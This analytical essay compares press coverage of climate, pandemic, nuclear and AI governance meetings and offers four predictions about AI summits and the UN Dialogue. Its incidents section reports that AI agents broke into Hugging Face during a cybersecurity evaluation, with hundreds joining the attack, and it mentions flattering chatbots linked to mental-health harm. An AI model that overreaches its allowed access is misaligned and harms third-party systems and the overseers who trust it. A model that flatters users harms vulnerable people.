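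On the last day, the leaders of fewer than thirty countries tried to write an agreement themselves. Barack Obama settled the final points in a room with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, announced the deal to reporters and flew home before the other delegations had approved it. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, objected during the night, so the conference could only "take note" of the Copenhagen Accord rather than adopt it.

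Publicity probably explains why Copenhagen produced an accord at all, since the leaders could hardly leave with nothing. The accord had some value. It included the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, and governments wrote both into a formal decision in Cancún a year later. But the pressure for a result by Friday night also led the leaders to exclude most of the countries whose consent they needed from their secret negotiation.

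By contrast, the French hosts of the 2015 Paris summit had about 150 leaders speak on the first day and then leave. Journalists could cover the speeches, and negotiators then had almost two weeks to work without the leaders there. More than 180 countries had announced their national targets in advance, so journalists could compare them and delegations had less to fight over in Paris. The United States and China had reached an understanding in November 2014 after months of secret talks. During the second week, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, consulted delegations in closed meetings of various sizes but regularly reported back to all of them.

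A small change on the last afternoon shows how a lack of drama could help. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. Obama's government feared that this legal duty would require the Senate's approval, which it had no hope of getting. The secretariat read out a list of technical corrections that included changing "shall" to "should", and Fabius declared the agreement adopted minutes later. An open debate on that word would have given every delegation a reason to defend its position for an audience at home.

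The Paris summit is some evidence for publicity before and after the bargaining and privacy during it, but comparing it with Copenhagen doesn't prove that this approach works, because the two summits differed in too many other ways. Governments had six more years to prepare for Paris, the United States and China were cooperating, and each country chose its own target, so there was less to agree on. Both summits were among the most heavily covered ever, which suggests that the amount of attention didn't decide the outcome.

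### Hostile publicity and the Pandemic Agreement

Publicity can also come from opponents. While governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, campaigners and politicians in several countries claimed that it would let WHO order lockdowns, impose vaccines or overrule national governments. More than 156,000 people signed a British petition demanding a referendum before the government signed the agreement, and Parliament debated the petition in April 2023. When Elon Musk wrote that countries should not cede authority to WHO, its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that they would not be doing so and that countries alone would decide what the agreement said. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support for the agreement.

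The claims were wrong. WHO can't impose the agreement on a country that doesn't ratify it, and negotiators added a clause saying that nothing in it gives WHO power to change national laws or require lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. They gave up little by adding it, because no government had proposed such powers. Critics had better grounds for asking what the agreement would cost and whether its promises on sharing vaccines could be kept, but the argument about sovereignty overshadowed these questions.

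The damage the campaign did is hard to measure. In May 2025 Slovakia, whose government included prominent critics of COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a vote in committee. The agreement passed by 124 votes to none, with eleven abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. The United States had already left the talks, after Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January. He had first tried to leave WHO in 2020, before anyone had proposed the treaty, so the false claims can't be the main reason for the withdrawal. They probably did make it riskier for conservative politicians to defend an agreement that few of their voters were asking for.

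WHO published several drafts, but governments did most of the line-by-line negotiation in private. This may have made compromise easier, but it also let people who already distrusted WHO imagine the worst. In Stasavage's terms, the public was highly uncertain about whose interests the negotiators were serving, which is when negotiating in private does the most harm. Webcasting the drafting sessions would not have persuaded the most committed opponents, but it might have reassured some of the people who signed the petition by showing them that delegates spent most of their time on patents, money and laboratory samples.

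The talks on the annex attracted much less public attention than the claims about sovereignty had, but negotiators still had no annex for the Assembly to adopt in May 2026. This casts some doubt on the idea that governments compromise more easily when nobody is watching. The dispute is between countries where new diseases are likely to appear, which want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples and genetic data, and countries with large drug companies, which want quick access to the samples and fewer obligations for those companies. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their production for WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but governments left the terms to the annex.

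## What the comparison predicts for AI governance meetings

Governments discuss how to govern AI in two series of meetings. One brings together national leaders and the heads of AI companies, in a different country each time. The other, which began in July 2026, is a two-day meeting of diplomats from the UN's member states. Both series are new, but AI already gets far more news coverage than nuclear weapons or pandemics usually do between crises.

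Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles on the risks of AI rose from 0.31 percent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.7 percent in 2025. The count is broad, since an article needed only one AI term and one risk term to qualify, and the Journal is a business newspaper. Even so, the 2025 share is well above the 1.56 percent that climate change averaged in the German newspapers Lochner and colleagues studied. If heavy coverage of a danger led to heavy coverage of the meetings about it, AI meetings should be among the best covered.

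### The leaders' summits and the UN Dialogue

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain limited it to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Its declaration on the risks of advanced AI had 29 signatories. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders met online. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes the most significant result as a promise by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers to write safety frameworks. These set out how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced systems tolerable.

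France invited far more people to Paris in February 2025 and presented the event as AI's equivalent of a COP, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. More than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, and the leaders talked mostly about investment and innovation. India added a huge public exhibition to the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, where 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration (Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The fifth summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the sixth in 2028 (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*).

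The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in 2025, and the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum at which all 193 member states sat with companies, academics and campaigners. Governments did not negotiate a text. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the discussions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any after that.

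The Dialogue also has its own panel of 40 scientists and other specialists, which reports every year. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Scoring the two series

The table scores both series from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong) on six features that might explain how much coverage a meeting gets. It includes COPs and the 2026 NPT conference for comparison. The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because the nuclear and climate meetings suggest that rank and a simple result matter much more than openness.

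| | Leaders' summits | UN Dialogue | COP | 2026 NPT conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of those attending | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Openness | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplicity of result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Organised public | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Local angle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

India's foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders in New Delhi, the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported. The Geneva session drew more than 60 ministers, far more than the NPT conference did that spring. But the United States sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office.

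The summits' frequency score is a little too high. The gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and the next gap will be sixteen. The Dialogue will be annual for at least two years, but nobody knows whether it will continue after that.

The Dialogue did well on openness. Its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the session. Governments ranked building poorer countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The summits are harder to follow. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of AI companies, complains that the way they are organised is opaque and that public participation is often a formality. In New Delhi anyone could visit the exhibition, but on the planned final day India's technology minister still declined to give details of the declaration.

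Reporters can summarise a summit by saying who signed the declaration and who refused, but a meeting that ends in a co-chairs' summary gives them no such result to report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, found that the governments in Geneva disagreed even about whether human rights should be the basis for governing AI. The only recurring theme it identified as a possible subject for commitments was wider access to the technology. That theme gives reporters in developing countries a local angle, though a weaker one than a national climate target.

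AI has no mass movement like those behind the climate marches or the Central Park rally of 1982. More than 1,000 organisations took part in Geneva, but they sent mostly professionals. Well-known researchers and company heads have repeatedly warned the public about the dangers of AI, yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that this had increased public interest in regulating it. The paper argues that talk of human extinction may be a poor way to mobilise people.

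### Four predictions

If AI meetings work like the earlier ones, four things should follow.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| General newspapers will leave the UN sessions mainly to specialists, however much they write about AI | Meier's six newspapers average more than three articles each on the May 2027 session, from a week before it to a week after |
| Leaders' summits will cause short peaks in coverage, and the peaks will shrink unless something is decided | Outside the host countries, the 2027 summit gets a larger coverage share than New Delhi did without deciding anything, or coverage of AI governance is still raised a month later |
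| A public quarrel will get more coverage than an agreement | At a summit with both, more articles lead with the agreement |
| An incident near a meeting will draw attention to itself more than to the meeting | More than one in ten articles on the incident mention the meeting, in the two weeks around it |

The limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they are based on past coverage. The six newspapers Meier studied averaged 2.2 articles on the 2015 NPT conference and 3.7 on the 2000 conference, each of which lasted four weeks. More than three articles would be a lot for a two-day session. The one-in-ten limit is far above the rate FAIR found in 2022, when fewer than one in a hundred newspaper mentions of nuclear weapons came with a mention of the treaty banning them.

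"Decided" also needs a definition, because if any declaration could count as a decision, the second prediction could never fail. Here it means making a new commitment that restricts what at least one major government or AI company may do. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul qualify, even though they were voluntary, but investment pledges do not.

### The first UN session

Reports of the Geneva session came largely from specialists and from organisations with a stake in it. Two trade press articles covered the opening: Davison's (2026) *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, on a South African technology site, and Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Digital Watch, which follows digital diplomacy, covered the preparations in *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. UN News also reported on the session, which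 the UN was hosting.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the start of the meeting in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) and the end in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). China wants a larger role in international AI governance and was about to host its own AI conference in Shanghai. Xinhua and both trade sites quoted the same line from António Guterres about AI advancing "at runaway speed", so most of this coverage may have started from one speech.

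These stories are only a selection, so they can't show that general newspapers ignored the session. A photographer for the news agency AFP was in the hall, and other reporters probably were too. Searching Meier's six newspapers from 29 June to 14 July would settle the question in an afternoon, but nobody seems to have done it.

Reporters had plenty to quote from the session. Guterres warned against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a joke about people who let AI write software they don't understand. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told delegates that 96 percent of sexual deepfakes reportedly target women and girls. The scientific panel reported that the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It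 also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harm.

But the panel's report was not new by the time the delegates met. UN News had run a story on Guterres welcoming it on 1 July, five days earlier. The panel's co-chairs also made no policy recommendations, because they thought that would politicise the evidence. They may be right, but without recommendations, reporters have no demands to hold governments to later. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 report had seven demands, and even then most stories mentioned only the death toll.

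Reported attendance was similar to that of a World Health Assembly. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170. The figures may differ because one counts registrations and the other attendance, a common reason for such differences at COPs.

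Those who stayed interested afterwards were mostly professionals. The day after the session, 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss next steps, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). All this fits the first prediction, but the New York session will be a stricter test because the UN's resident correspondents are based nearby and a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's wider digital agreement, will take place at the same time.

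### How large the summits' peaks were

The leaders' summits reached general newspapers. The Times reported in 2023 that the United States would join Sunak's summit to rein in "existential" risks from AI. A writer at the University of Nottingham found about 200 articles on AI and existential risk in British newspapers going back to 2007, of which this was the latest. The summit was therefore prompting coverage of an unusual subject before it opened.

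The New Delhi summit was also well covered abroad. ThePrint's *'Global summit-turned-hype show' to 'unignorable market'* (2026) collects foreign reactions, including The Economist's description of India as "tech-mad". Much of this coverage was about India's ambitions and whether the country could afford them. TIME (2026) called the event the largest AI summit ever held, but its report on the last scheduled day had few details of the declaration.

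India delayed the declaration until the following day to get more signatures, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). It had over 70 at that point. The number grew to 88 and later to 92, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026). The delay may have reduced coverage somewhat, because reporters who had come for the previous days' speeches had to write about the summit without knowing what participants had agreed.

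The crowds in New Delhi are poor evidence of attention elsewhere. LatestLY reports that about 600,000 people attended in person. *Scaling the summit*, an article in the Indian technology institute magazine Shaastra, gives over 500,000 visits in six days, a figure that can count the same person more than once. The livestreams had just over 900,000 views in total, about 1.5 times the attendance LatestLY reports. That is a small online audience for an event about a technology used all over the world, although it leaves out people who watched on television or saw clips elsewhere.

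The summit also seems to have had little effect on press coverage of AI in the following months. In *Perceptions of AI*, a study for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles that 500 major news outlets published in the first half of 2026. The executive summary attributes the main changes in AI coverage to events such as the war between the United States and Iran, Anthropic's clashes with the US government and the Pope's warnings, and doesn't mention New Delhi. CARMA's clients are companies, so it had more reason to look for chief executives than for diplomats. Still, the summary would probably have mentioned the summit if it had changed how the press covered AI.

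An expert's early prediction points the same way. In January 2026, IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* predicted that the summit would set the tone for the rest of the year. Its writer, who works for this association of privacy professionals, was less certain after the summit.

The peaks were probably short, as predicted. It is unclear whether they are shrinking, because nobody seems to have counted coverage of all four summits in the same newspapers. The earlier evidence for shrinking is also mixed. COPs added more to German coverage as the decades passed, even though many of them decided very little, and only the recent figures from French broadcasting show a clear decline. This prediction is the most likely of the four to be wrong.

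Search data don't yet show how much public attention AI summits draw. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) measures American interest in AI through Google searches for 20 terms, but its data are monthly, so the effect of a two-day summit can't be separated from that of other AI news. The index had a correlation of 0.57 with surveys that asked Americans how much they had heard about AI, but there were only three surveys, too few for the figure to mean much. A better test would use daily searches for each summit's name made outside the host country, since many people in Delhi who looked up the summit there presumably wanted tickets or information about road closures.

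### Quarrels and agreements

In Paris, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. CSIS says the two refusals dominated the news. In his first speech abroad as American vice-president, JD Vance criticised European regulation, then left before the president of the European Commission spoke. Ground News, a site that collects reports on the same story from many outlets, groups 94 articles on the refusals under *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, which may include several copies of one agency report.

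The United States did sign the final statement in New Delhi, although Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". According to IAPP, the summit had no standout moment like Vance's speech. An agreement that included both the United States and China thus seems to have been less memorable than one the United States had refused to join.

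Vance outranked Kratsios, and his government had been in office for only three weeks, so journalists would have reported almost anything he said. His rank and the newness of his government may therefore explain the Paris coverage as much as the quarrel does, which weakens this comparison.

One dispute at the AI summit in New Delhi did draw a lot of coverage. On 20 February, members of the youth wing of India's main opposition party, some of them shirtless, briefly protested in the exhibition hall. The governing party accused them of trying to sabotage the country's image. Ground News lists 58 articles in a group that includes this dispute. Because the dispute was between Indian parties, it probably added a good deal to coverage of the summit but almost nothing to coverage of how to govern AI.

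Seoul is the best test of the reverse case, in which governments and companies agree on something substantial without a public fight. China didn't sign the Seoul Declaration, but it didn't publicly dispute it either. If the third prediction is right, Seoul should have received less coverage than Paris despite producing more concrete commitments, much as the NPT conference of 2000 agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament and got only 22 articles. Seoul is probably the least known of the four summits, but it also had the fewest leaders present, and no one has counted its coverage against that of the others.

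### Incidents near a meeting

In July 2026, the month of the Geneva session, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

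An incident like this would be a good test of the fourth prediction if it became public shortly before or during a meeting, so the date of the first news reports matters more than the date of the break-in. If the reports appeared after 7 July, the incident can't have affected how newspapers covered the session as it happened, though reporters could still have mentioned Geneva when they wrote about the agents. If the reports appeared earlier, the delegates would have had a fresh example of the danger they had come to discuss, and the lack of any link in the coverage would strongly support the prediction.

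So far there is no good evidence that coverage connected the break-in to the Geneva session. Tanner and colleagues' briefing for an expert discussion on 23 July describes the session in detail without mentioning the break-in. But they may have finished it before the story was widely known, and a briefing for specialists is no substitute for a search of newspapers, so the case doesn't yet count for or against the prediction.

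An older case would be easier to check. On 27 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit, the success of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day. The story was as much about business as danger, but it was the kind of surprise that made governments worry about losing control of the technology. Counting how many articles on DeepSeek between then and 11 February mentioned the summit would show whether a shock in the same field draws attention to a meeting. The summit and DeepSeek were easy to link, since French politicians wanted to show that Europe could compete too. If few articles mentioned the summit even so, the prediction would be better supported.

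### Why AI may be different

These predictions could fail because AI meetings differ from nuclear and pandemic meetings in several ways, most obviously in that the heads of AI companies are celebrities. Bletchley ended with a conversation between Sunak and Elon Musk. It was formally a separate event, but CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* treats it as a fitting conclusion to the summit. No warhead manufacturer has played a similar role at an NPT conference. In Sanchis's sample, chief executives made up 30 percent of the leading groups of commentators on AI and other senior executives made up another 25 percent, compared with 22 percent for regulators. Among the ten most prominent individuals, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI accounted for 58 percent of the coverage.

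The fame of AI executives could make a summit newsworthy even if few presidents come. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company all went to New Delhi. But reporters may cover famous guests for reasons unrelated to the meeting, as they did with Obama and his guests at the Nuclear Security Summits. The executives also attend other events. In June 2026 several of them had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France, and the leaders' final texts didn't refer to the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers. The executives' fame will therefore probably bring more coverage than the summits' decisions deserve, without making the UN sessions better known.

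The number of people who use AI is a weaker reason to expect a difference. More than a billion people use it and can see its effects on homework or office jobs, while nobody uses a nuclear weapon in daily life. However, everybody gets ill, and the World Health Assembly is still obscure. Familiarity with a product makes people interested in the product, but they will follow a meeting only if it might change what they can do with it. Child safety is the subject most likely to draw public attention, because parents are numerous and easy to organise. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and the G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting minors online. If a future session discussed a minimum age for chatbots, the first prediction could fail quickly.

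AI also changes much faster than the other dangers. The UN panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of five to sixteen between the New Delhi summit and the next leaders' summit sixteen months later. News about AI is therefore unlikely to go stale in the way climate editors complain about, so AI may avoid the later stages of Downs's cycle for some time.

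Because AI changes quickly, each meeting can cover new dangers, but a declaration that diplomats drafted in the spring may look dated by the summer. The panel's annual report could benefit more from the pace of change. If it included the same simple measure every year, like the Doomsday Clock, reporters could immediately say how much had changed.

The most serious of these differences is that AI meetings compete with many other events for news coverage, which mostly makes the predictions more likely to come true. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements (Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). Laws also prompt much of the coverage. Shen traced the peaks in AI-risk articles related to misinformation mainly to the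 EU's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The Seoul summit may have contributed to those commitments, but Shen's summary doesn't mention any summit.

The early summits all competed with other AI news. Two days before Bletchley opened, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. On the day Seoul opened, EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had just accused OpenAI of releasing a voice that sounded like hers. On the first day in Paris, investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In the five weeks before the UN session in Geneva, Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and a memorandum on its military use.

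An editor with one reporter on AI had good reason to prefer most of these stories to a summit, because a law changes what companies have to do and none of the summit declarations has been binding. Climate summits face less of this competition. In the German study, a new national climate law added only a fifth as much climate coverage in total as a COP did.

### The closest precedents

So far, the AI leaders' summits most resemble the Nuclear Security Summits, which also moved between countries, relied on voluntary promises and brought in dozens of leaders whose other business filled much of the coverage. The nuclear summits stopped when the American president who had started them left office. The AI summits have continued since Sunak, who started them, lost power in July 2024, and four other governments have since hosted one or agreed to. Hosts also benefit from holding a summit, as DFRLab's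 *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) points out. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, but the New Delhi summit went ahead and drew far more people.

France's comparison with the COPs is still premature. At a COP, reporters can check governments against their own national targets. The AI summits have changed their title and emphasis almost every time, from safety to action to impact. Nadesalingam complains in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that they have become a showcase for companies. The only promise that was easy to check was the one companies made in Seoul to write safety frameworks. According to CSIS, many of them had done so by the Paris summit, but none presented its framework there. They talked about innovation and showed their new products instead. If the French hosts had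 asked each company to report publicly on its promise, reporters would have had something to compare from one year to the next.

The Dialogue most resembles the World Health Assembly. Both are open to nearly every country, attract a few thousand people and discuss too many subjects to fit in one headline. But the Dialogue can't adopt anything, while the Assembly can adopt regulations and treaties, so unless that changes, the Dialogue will probably be even less well known.

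The next leaders' summit will allow an unusually direct comparison between the two series. It will meet in Palexpo, the Geneva exhibition centre that hosted the Dialogue, and alongside the same UN technology fair, AI for Good, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The host country's press will also be the same. The main differences should be the rank of the guests and the presence of company heads. AI may be more or less prominent in the news by then, so researchers would need to compare each meeting's share of AI articles rather than of all articles. If the summit's share is barely larger than the Dialogue's, leaders and celebrities attract less coverage than the nuclear meetings suggest.
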